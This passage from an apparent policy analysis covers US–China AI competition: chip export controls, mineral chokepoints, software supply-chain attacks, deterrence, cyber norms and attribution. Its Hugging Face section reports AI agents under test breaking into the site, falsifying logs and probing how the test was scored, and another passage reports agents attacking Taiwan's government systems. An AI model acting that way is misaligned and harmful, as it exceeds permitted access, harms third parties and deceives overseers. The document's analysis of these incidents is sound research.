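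Hendrycks and Khoja would treat much of this hardening as provocation. They argue that a state which fortifies its AI while refusing inspections confirms that its intentions are hostile. But such a state might equally fear theft, or drone attacks like those on data centres in 2026. Resilience also takes time to build, and the period before it is complete could be the most dangerous, because a rival that expected to lose the ability to stop a project soon would have a reason to attack while it still could.

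## How suppliers of chips, parts and software change the calculation

A state that supplies its rival can slow the rival's AI without attacking a data centre. It can refuse to sell the next shipment of chips, or sell chips it can monitor. Much of the dependence in AI is lopsided. For example, China needs chips designed in the United States, and American manufacturers need minerals from China. This weakens the argument for restraint, which relies on two states sharing a dependence that neither could damage without suffering itself.

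The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) call the use of such a position "weaponized interdependence". International flows of money, data and goods tend to pass through a few hubs that nearly everyone uses. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect information about its users, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after a prison design that lets one guard watch every cell. It can also cut an adversary off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. A chokepoint is a widely used supplier or component that few of those who depend on it can replace.

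A state can use its authority over a hub only if its laws and agencies let it give orders to the companies there. Farrell and Newman show this by comparing the system that banks use to send each other payment messages with the internet. The United States and its allies could watch the payment system and shut countries out of it. On the internet, Washington could make American companies hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions for cutting other states off. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the concept by the bargaining advantage the state gains, so a threat to cut someone off may be enough.

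Farrell and Newman present their theory as an alternative to the view that networks make states about equally vulnerable to each other, and they cite Nye's claim about entanglement as an example of that view. The two theories can both be true of the same pair of countries. Nye describes a state that would hurt itself by attacking, while Farrell and Newman describe one whose position in the network lets it hurt others with little harm to itself. In the earlier formula, D is small for the state at the hub and large for its customers, so dependence restrains the customers more.

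### Selling chips, or refusing to

The United States first imposed sweeping restrictions on sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. It tightened them a year later because Nvidia and others had designed chips that fell just below the limits. The controls also require a company with its headquarters in China to get a licence wherever it operates, according to guidance from the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026). A November 2026 rule extended the licence requirement to rented chips and gives data centres that already serve Chinese customers 90 days to obtain approval, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*.

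Meanwhile, in December 2025, President Trump had agreed to loosen export controls and let Nvidia sell the H200, which is a generation behind its best chips, to approved Chinese customers. The resulting rule in the Federal Register limits shipments to China and Macau to half the number sold for use in the United States. It also requires buyers to screen their own customers, so that nobody on an American blacklist uses the chips remotely. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that American officials hoped the sales would slow China's push for its own chips.

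By May 2026 the United States had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to licensing data relayed by Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*. Beijing then restricted the imports. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, though several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong equaled about a fifth of ChinaTalk's April estimate of China's total computing capacity.

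On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China, but did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* puts its sales of these chips to China at $2.4 billion in the previous quarter, only about 2% of its revenue. Chinese companies have more at stake than Nvidia. According to ASPI, Tencent's president said the new rules on rented chips "set everyone back in China" and would delay the training of new models.

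Americans disagree about whether selling chips to China preserves or wastes their leverage. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Congress in December that a complete ban would push China to develop its own industry, while sales would keep it dependent on American technology. Anthropic's Amodei had written in January that China would build its own chips "one way or another" and that American chips would only help it in the meantime. Both men have a commercial interest, since Nvidia wants customers and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) also quotes the financier Louis-Vincent Gave, who compares Huang's approach to a drug dealer's.

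Beijing's behaviour mostly supports Amodei. In November 2025, before Washington offered the H200, China told new data centre projects with state funding to use only domestic AI chips. In December it required chipmakers to use domestic equipment for at least half of any new capacity, according to The Straits Times' *How China has expanded its economic toolkit during its trade truce* (2026). A government that leaves 600,000 good chips in a warehouse does not seem easy to make dependent on American chips. But Huang is probably right that bans add to the pressure. Shares in the Chinese chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9% after the November rule, as investors expected more demand for Chinese chips.

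If China still expects to buy American chips next year, it has something to lose by attacking an American developer. Trump has raised the possibility of letting China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips after two or three years, once newer chips have overtaken them, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Such an offer could encourage restraint if Beijing believed it and still wanted the chips by then.

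### China's minerals

China also controls chokepoints in the supply chain. In December 2024 it responded to American chip controls by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and military equipment. American government estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) put China's share of world production at 99% for low-purity gallium but only 36% for mined antimony, so the ban would be easier to get around for antimony than for gallium.

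China's April 2025 controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, had a quicker effect. American carmakers had shortages within weeks. Analysts cited in NDTV's *Under Cover Of Trade Truce With Trump, China Expands Economic Pressure Toolkit* say this helped bring Trump to the negotiating table.

That October, Beijing announced broader rules that closely resembled the American ones. Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025) explains that they covered certain foreign products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. In *EMERGENCY POD* (Schneider and Ottinger, 2025), former White House official Chris McGuire said the rules named advanced chip production, but that chipmakers need only small quantities of rare earths. Small quantities are easier to stockpile or smuggle, so this threat may be weaker against TSMC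 than against a car factory.

China suspended many of these controls after Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce in late October 2025. The truce rested partly on a tacit bargain in which China kept exporting the minerals and the United States imposed no new technology restrictions, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). The US rule on rented chips, announced on 16 November 2026, strained that bargain, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day.

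The ministry could have carried out that threat by letting its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony expire as scheduled on 27 November. Instead, it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. The extension was short, and China kept its general licensing rules and its ban on sales to the American military, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

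This is a rare case in which outsiders can see one of two interdependent rivals decide not to use a weapon, but dependence may not have been the reason. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* says both leaders wanted to avoid hurting their own economies, which is Nye's explanation. But it also quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thinks China needed to stop a spiral of further American controls, which is fear of retaliation. A trade ministry also made this decision in the middle of negotiations, and an intelligence agency deciding whether to disable a data centre might reason differently.

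### Whether a ban can replace sabotage

A refusal to sell chips and an attack on a training cluster both leave a rival with less computing capacity. The refusal is usually safer because it is open and reversible, and other governments recognise it as a trade dispute. A state that can slow its rival by withholding chips therefore gains less from sabotage. In the earlier example, an attack with a benefit of 100 gave a lightly dependent state a net gain of 17. If export controls had already caused part of the delay, reducing the attack's benefit to 70, the net gain would fall to 2.

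Export controls also work slowly, because they reduce the number of chips a rival can buy next year but cannot stop a training run on chips it already has. Some buyers also get around them. Jensen Huang conceded to a Senate committee on 3 December that Nvidia's chips had probably reached buyers who should not have had them, according to Associated Press' *Jensen Huang concedes that computers with Nvidia’s chips have been improperly diverted* (2026). A licensing rule would therefore be little help to a government that believed a rival was months from a decisive breakthrough.

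American export controls make the damage from an attack last longer, because a Chinese developer that lost a cluster of restricted Nvidia chips could not legally replace them. If the longer disruption raised the benefit of sabotage from 70 to 120, the attacker's net gain would rise from 2 to 27. Export controls can therefore replace sabotage while the rivalry is slow, but they make sabotage more effective if one side becomes desperate for a delay.

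China's minerals are a poorer substitute for sabotage. A gallium shortage would hurt factories that make new equipment, probably only after they had used up their stocks, and would not directly delay an American training run. China has gained more by using its mineral controls as a bargaining tool, so they may help it regain access to chips without an attack.

### Hidden functions and location checks

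A supplier that keeps selling may have another advantage, because it knows its product better than the buyer does. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with American export rules, and to submit documents. The regulator cited calls by American politicians for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It did not publish evidence that the H20 had either function.

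Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, meaning hidden ways to access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post that chips should not have kill switches, because hackers would eventually exploit them. Nvidia had an obvious reason to reassure Chinese customers, but lying would have been risky, since one proven kill switch could lose it sales all over the world. An outside inspector might find a hidden function but could hardly prove that there was none, because an AI chip has tens of billions of transistors and runs software that its maker can update.

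The main American proposal, the Chip Security Act, would require exported AI chips to include a way of verifying their location. The bill, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, is narrower than a kill switch requirement. In one verification method, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond and must go both ways, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 45 milliseconds to answer a server there, which is too slow to confirm a claim that it was in nearby Malaysia.

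In Farrell and Newman's terms, a location check is a panopticon, while a kill switch would be a chokepoint inside the buyer's own building. Beijing has some reason to doubt that the two would stay separate, because a chip's maker might later change the software to disable the chip when the location check fails.

Selling a rival faulty goods has a precedent. Gus Weiss, a White House official under Ronald Reagan, wrote in a CIA journal that the United States had let Soviet agents acquire defective computer chips and flawed turbines. Weiss helped plan the operation, so he was not a neutral witness. Others dispute a later claim that the operation caused a huge pipeline explosion. Because the Soviet buyers were evading an embargo, they could not ask the manufacturer for help, and Chinese companies that smuggle Nvidia chips have the same difficulty.

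If the United States did have a kill switch in Nvidia's chips, it could stop a Chinese training run without damaging a building. But everyone would know the United States was responsible, and foreign customers would start looking for chips they could trust. The switch would be usable only once, probably in a war, and the likely loss of Nvidia's foreign business would discourage its use in a lesser dispute.

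Suspicion can lead countries to rely less on foreign suppliers even if the products contain no hidden functions. In January 2026, China told its companies to stop using security software from more than a dozen American and Israeli firms. American regulators are considering a ban on new Chinese models of optical transceivers, the devices that turn electrical signals into light and connect chips across a cluster. According to ASPI's digest, Amazon, Google and Meta lobbied against the ban, which suggests they would find the Chinese devices hard to replace.

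### Repairs that depend on a rival

The disruption from an attack on a data centre lasts until the damage is repaired, so it matters who makes the parts. Transformers, which lower the voltage of grid electricity to a level the site can use, are among the slowest to replace. Two American plants can make the large units that the most important data centres need, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. The institute says delivery times have grown from under a year to more than four years, but elsewhere in the same article it says only that they exceed two years. The figures may refer to different transformer sizes or different dates.

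The institute also says that China makes more than 70% of the world's transformer steel. This does not mean that 70% of American transformers depend on China, because China uses much of its steel at home and the United States imports many finished transformers from Mexico and South Korea. A Chinese embargo would still affect the world price of the steel and might delay production in those two countries. For other parts, such as generators, it is even harder to establish from public sources where American supplies come from.

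Harris and Harris's $20,000 attack would be so cheap partly because the parts are so hard to replace, and they think China could exploit the delay. TIME reports that they expect waiting times for Chinese generators, transformers and other components to "start to lengthen mysteriously" as China diverts them to its own sites. They also expect China to hold back parts for damaged American data centres if it thinks the United States is close to superintelligence.

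Dependence on a rival's parts gives the rival less reason for restraint, because it can prolong the damage from sabotage by delaying replacements. If an attack destroys a component that normally takes six months to replace, and the supplier's government finds reasons to hold up the order for another six, the attack causes a year's delay. It would be hard to prove that the additional delay was deliberate, since buyers already wait years for some of these parts, and the supplier would lose no more than a few sales.

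This is one of the easier problems to fix. A developer could keep a spare for each component that would otherwise take months to replace, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute wants the government to build a reserve of important grid equipment. Manufacturers often build large transformers to order, so one from another site may not fit. But a spare transformer costs far less than leaving chips idle for six months, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars by the earlier estimate for a $2 billion site.

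### Software that everyone installs

AI developers write only part of the software they use and assemble the rest from free packages, which their computers download automatically from public collections such as the Python Package Index (PyPI). An attacker who gets malicious code into a popular package can reach thousands of organisations without breaking into any of them.

*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes a late 2022 attack on users of test versions of PyTorch, one of the main tools for training AI models. These versions needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch's developers kept in their own package repository. The attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. The standard installation program gave PyPI priority, so it installed the malicious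 package, which then sent out usernames, system settings and files from the user's home directory.

A similar attack in 2026 targeted more valuable information. On 17 November, hackers published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a free toolkit for building AI agents, through its official page on PyPI. The code stole login details for Amazon and Microsoft cloud services, OpenAI, and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The toolkit has about 200,000 downloads a month, including automated ones, but one company's computers may account for many of them, so the number of victims could be much smaller. The reports in ASPI's digest do not attribute the attack to anyone.

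Stolen login details can serve a spy or a saboteur. If the code had deleted files instead, shared dependence on the software would have been a stronger reason for restraint than anywhere else in the supply chain. Chinese and American developers use PyTorch and many of the same packages, so a Chinese agency that planted destructive code in one of them would risk wrecking its own country's training runs. This is a reason to expect restraint only from attackers who can't control where the code takes effect.

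North Korea's alleged theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025 shows that some attackers can compromise a shared supplier and still hit only chosen targets. Hackers altered the web software of Safe, a service that many companies used to approve transfers. Every customer who loaded the page received the altered code, but it was written to act only on transfers by particular accounts, including Bybit's. The thieves took about $1.5 billion. The FBI blamed North Korea, which has denied earlier accusations of hacking. An attacker could use the same method against AI developers by writing code that does nothing unless it is running on a particular company's network.

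Model files can carry malicious code too. Smith and Ingram report that researchers found more than 100 malicious model files on Hugging Face in early 2024, many in a format that can run commands when opened. They recommend checking digital signatures and testing downloaded models on isolated machines. A developer can also install only copies of software packages that its own staff have examined. This slows ordinary work and may delay urgent security fixes, but it keeps a poisoned update from going straight to the training cluster.

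### What happens as the two sides separate

Until November 2026, China's dependence on rented chips was growing. The Institute for Progress had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing capacity would come from overseas data centres and another 7% from smuggled chips. If the new American rule works, most of the rented share will disappear. Chinese developers will then rely more on domestic chips housed in China, and an attack on an American cloud company will harm them less.

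The opposite argument is that an independent China would also have less reason to attack. Japan attacked in 1941 partly because it feared that the American embargo would cripple it. A country that makes its own chips is not vulnerable in that way, so it can wait and compete.

We can test this claim with the earlier formula. With a 50% chance of success, a cost of 5 and an expected loss of 18 from retaliation, an attack brings a net gain only if its benefit exceeds the harm to the attacker by more than 46. If independence reduces that harm from 60 to 20, an attack becomes more likely unless the benefit also falls. The table compares four situations, again with invented numbers.

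| China's situation | Benefit of attack (B) | Harm to itself (D) | Net gain from attack | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent, with supplies still arriving | 100 | 60 | −3 | 0 |
| Cut off, before its own chips are ready | 100 | 20 | +17 | −10 |
| Independent and level with the United States | 60 | 20 | −3 | 0 |
| Independent but still far behind | 100 | 20 | +17 | 0 |

Independence makes China less of a threat in the third row but not in the fourth. The difference depends on whether independence also removes China's fear of losing the race, which chips alone may not do. If China made all its own chips but thought the United States was about to build superintelligence, it would still want to stop the project. It might gain more from an attack than it would have before independence, because its own clusters would keep running while the American ones were out of action.

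The second row describes the most dangerous situation. A government can cut off supplies in a day, but a new chip industry takes years to build. During those years, China would have lost most of the dependence that restrained it without gaining the security of self-sufficiency. The November rule moves China towards this position, although smuggling, its existing chips and the stock in Hong Kong reduce the effect. Beijing has so far responded with protests and negotiations.

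States that depend little on each other do not necessarily attack each other. The United States and the Soviet Union traded little for most of the Cold War, and neither bombed the other's weapons laboratories. But the threat of nuclear retaliation gave them a much stronger reason for restraint than trade could have, and it is unclear whether a disguised attack on a training cluster would provoke a comparable response.

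The United States is also trying to become more independent. In November Trump promoted deals with India, Australia and Japan to reduce reliance on "any single foreign supplier" of critical minerals, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. If the deals succeed, China will find it harder to withhold materials that American factories need, and will lose its best peaceful response to the next round of chip controls. Its remaining options, such as cyberattacks, may be more dangerous.

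## Retaliation, agreed limits and the problem of knowing who attacked

As trade gives the United States and China less reason to avoid attacking each other's AI, their restraint depends more on fear of retaliation and on agreed rules. A victim can retaliate, or accuse an attacker of breaking a rule, only if it knows who attacked it.

### What the two governments have threatened and done

Neither the American nor the Chinese government appears to have said publicly what it would do if another state stole a frontier model's weights or wrecked a training cluster. In October 2024 an American national security memorandum made it official policy to protect the country's AI from foreign spies. But *AI Security Priorities* points out that Washington has never said how it would respond to an attack, so adversaries may reasonably find the risk acceptable. China usually threatens unspecified countermeasures,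 as it did after the American accusations about distillation.

The United States and China have both answered alleged spying with measures that did little harm to the other state. On 26 August 2026 the US Justice Department seized the internet domains behind two hacking tools, QScan and QTRouter. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that Chinese contractors built the tools and that their employer's clients included China's Ministry of State Security and its armed forces. The group had been active since 2018, and its alleged intrusions included Energy Department laboratories. New domains are cheap, so the seizure disrupted the hackers more than it punished the government they allegedly worked for. Similarly, in April 2025 police in Harbin put three alleged NSA employees on a wanted list, accusing them of hacking the Asian Winter Games, but the three are unlikely to go there and be arrested.

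These cases are a poor guide to how either government would react to destruction. The attack on Sony Pictures is a closer precedent, because it wiped the company's computers. The United States responded within weeks with sanctions on North Korean organisations and officials. A wrecked frontier cluster would matter far more to Washington than a film studio did, and the response might be much harsher, but a foreign planner would have to guess how harsh.

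### How vague a threat should be

*AI Security Priorities* proposes a national AI deterrence strategy to reduce the guesswork. A heading in the paper ranks the proposal tenth in importance, but the experts' scores put it first of 68, at 46.89 against 46.75 for the runner-up. That first place is fragile because the paper converted ratings from one to five into a scale on which a five counts as 100 and a four as only 10. The published figures are consistent with nine ratings, four of them fives. If one of those four experts had given a four instead, the proposal would have dropped to seventh.

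The strategy would consist of a detailed, mostly secret policy for officials and a shorter, deliberately vaguer public statement. Its threats might include economic sanctions and diplomatic penalties. No US government office is currently responsible for writing the strategy. The paper also concedes that calling AI systems strategic assets could alert attackers to their value and weakness.

Governments have good reasons to be somewhat vague about which attacks they would punish. If a government promised to punish only thefts above a certain value, thieves could stay just below it. A precise promise can also force a government to choose between escalating foolishly and losing credibility. Emily Harding of CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants the United States to treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the country, without naming the companies. She would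 answer the first test of this policy with "decisive force".

A rival can cross a vague line by mistake. China might not know whether the policy covered an American-owned data centre in Indonesia, or a cluster that a small developer had rented. Harding's proposal also doesn't separate theft from destruction, but it should, because threatening the same retaliation for both can make destruction the better option. In the earlier illustrative example, with retaliation of 10 for theft and 60 for destruction, a state that depended little on its target preferred theft, by 22 to 17. If the United States threatened 60 for both, the same state would prefer to wreck the cluster, since theft would be worth only 7 and destruction still 17.

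A government can therefore keep its exact response secret, but it should make clear that destruction would bring a much heavier penalty than theft.

### The 2015 agreement on theft

The 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi is the main precedent for a limit on theft. Each government promised not to conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets and other business information meant to give its companies a commercial advantage. The deal also set up regular ministerial talks and a hotline.

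Chinese hacking of American companies fell, but the decline began too early for the agreement to explain all of it. The security firm FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by the China-based groups it tracked had dropped sharply since mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. It linked the drop to China's military reforms, public exposure of the hacking and action by the US government. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, so some of the decline may be due to hackers becoming more careful.

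If the agreement reduced theft at all, it probably did so for no more than three years. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. A month later the United States charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign linked to the Ministry of State Security. The hackers had allegedly broken into companies that manage other firms' computers and used that access to reach those firms. China denied the accusations.

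The agreement would offer AI developers little protection today even if both sides kept it. A spy agency that stole model weights to help its own hackers or weapons designers could say it had no commercial purpose. The agreement also covers only theft, not sabotage.

### The UN norm on critical infrastructure

In 2015 the UN General Assembly endorsed 11 voluntary norms for states' behaviour in cyberspace. Under one of them, states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure, or impair its use in providing services to the public, in breach of their obligations under international law.

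Russia helped write the norms. In the month the General Assembly endorsed them, a cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid left about 225,000 people without electricity for several hours. Nye attributes the attack to Russia. His Foreign Affairs article, *The End of Cyber-Anarchy?*, discusses it and argues that violations weaken norms without making them useless, since an agreed norm helps a victim justify its response and recruit allies. He also notes that governments took two decades after Hiroshima to agree the first major nuclear treaties. This is a fair defence of norms in general, but a developer worried about an attack next year can't wait that long for an agreement.

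It is also doubtful that the norm covers a training cluster. The grid that supplies the cluster provides a public service, as does a cloud region used by banks and hospitals, but a cluster that is still training a model serves nobody outside the company. Later UN work left each state to decide which of its own infrastructure is critical. The United States could therefore list frontier clusters, but China would not have to accept that a cluster training a commercial model deserved the same protection as a water supply.

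A training cluster has even less legal protection in war. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which binds China and Russia, allows attacks on objects that make an effective contribution to military action, if destroying them would bring a definite military advantage at the time. The United States never ratified the protocol but applies a similar test, which it reads more broadly to include industries that sustain a war effort.

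An attacker would probably argue that armed forces use the developer's models. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A lawyer for the other side could reply that a model still months from completion gives nobody a definite advantage now. The answer would depend on how close the model was to use and what the armed forces planned to do with it.

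Even when the target is lawful, an attacker must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. A dedicated cluster has few staff and may have no outside customers, whereas disabling a shared cloud region could disrupt hospitals. The law therefore protects the shared region more than the dedicated cluster, as entanglement does.

The law of war may protect data less than it protects machines. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), an influential but unofficial study of international law in cyberspace, reports that most of its experts thought data was not an "object" under that law. If they are right, a saboteur who deleted every checkpoint but left the cluster working might not break the rules that protect civilian objects. Harding doubts that Iran or Russia would care about such distinctions. But both claimed military reasons for their strikes on data centres in 2026,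 so they at least wanted the attacks to look lawful.

### The US–China dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 that their governments should talk about AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Officials held the first talks in September, as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

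After the two presidents met in Washington later that month, both governments announced, in separate statements, a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit produced no formal agreement on AI.

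The channel seems to be meant for accidents and criminals. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the summit that the two sides had discussed uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the Arabic news site Arab48. In a November speech, he described a direct way for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A government could use such a channel to admit that a company's model had escaped control. It could also deny responsibility for a wrecked cluster, but the other side would have little reason to believe the denial.

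A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither side had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree which ones to share. He thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent getting into websites or other systems without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Under Chan's test, Washington might not be told about an agent that copied files from a Chinese developer but did no damage.

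Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in mid-November. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes this. The promise would not prevent a human from ordering an attack on a training cluster. Neither government appears to have announced that the dialogue session promised for November took place.

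Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings with a narrow agenda, modelled on the two countries' military talks about safety at sea. Those talks, which began in 1998, show that such arrangements can survive a long rivalry. But China cancelled them in August 2022 in protest at Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. An AI channel that closed whenever relations worsened would be unavailable when a mistaken accusation was most dangerous.

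### The agents at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 showed how hard it can be to identify an attacker at first. Between 11 and 13 July, intruders broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, says the company found on 20 July that the likely culprits were its own AI agents. The agents were being tested on their hacking skills. According to a Reuters report relayed by VOA, nearly 700 of them got into the site and tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs.

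For four days, the public knew about the attack but not its source. An investigator who saw hundreds of coordinated intruders covering their tracks could easily have suspected a state. METR, an AI testing organisation that investigated the attack, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, a motive few investigators would have guessed.

OpenAI solved this case by examining its own systems. That method would not work if the attacker ran a freely available model on its own machines, because no AI company would have a record of what the model did. Investigators may not know which model to trace. According to Lee, up to eight AI agents spent four days in early July attacking government systems in Taiwan. They compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli security firm Dream, which reported the attack, could not tell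 which model the agents had used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion but did not name a culprit.

A failure at a training cluster could also come from a criminal seeking a ransom, or from an angry employee, as ByteDance alleged in its own case. It could be an ordinary fault, like the one at the American aviation facility. A third country could also stage an attack to set Washington and Beijing against each other. A text published by Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that the major powers distrust each other so much that each could easily mistake an incident involving AI for deliberate escalation.

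### Why retaliation can wait

Past attributions took much longer than four days. The FBI publicly blamed North Korea for the Sony attack 25 days after it became known, and the White House took nearly eight months to blame Russia for NotPetya. Intelligence agencies may have known sooner. *AI Security Priorities* says the US government usually identifies the source of a major cyber operation but finds it harder to publish convincing proof. Without that proof, the accused state can deny responsibility, and Washington has more difficulty winning allies' support for a response.

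Suppose an American cluster fails, and the evidence gives a 60% chance that China was responsible and a 40% chance of some other cause. If the United States retaliates at once, there is a 40% chance that it will punish China for something China didn't do. Suppose instead that it first investigates for two weeks, with an 80% chance of finding another cause if there is one. If it finds none, the chance that China was responsible rises to 88% (0.6 ÷ 0.68).

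Those two weeks of delay would do the United States very little harm. The government's ability to impose sanctions or launch a cyberattack does not depend on a training cluster, whereas a nuclear power may fear that it will lose its missiles if it does not fire them quickly. If the attack is still going on, the developer can disconnect its machines without knowing who is responsible. Harding is right that a weak response could invite more attacks, but a strong response two weeks later would still show that sabotage has consequences.

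Hasty retaliation can also weaken deterrence. In the earlier example, an expected punishment of 18 was just enough to deter a heavily dependent state, because attacking would have left it 3 worse off than restraint. This assumed that the state would not be blamed if it did not attack. If it has a 10% chance of suffering the same retaliation of 60 for someone else's attack, it expects to lose 6 even if it shows restraint. Attacking then adds only 12 to its expected punishment and leaves it 3 better off than restraint.
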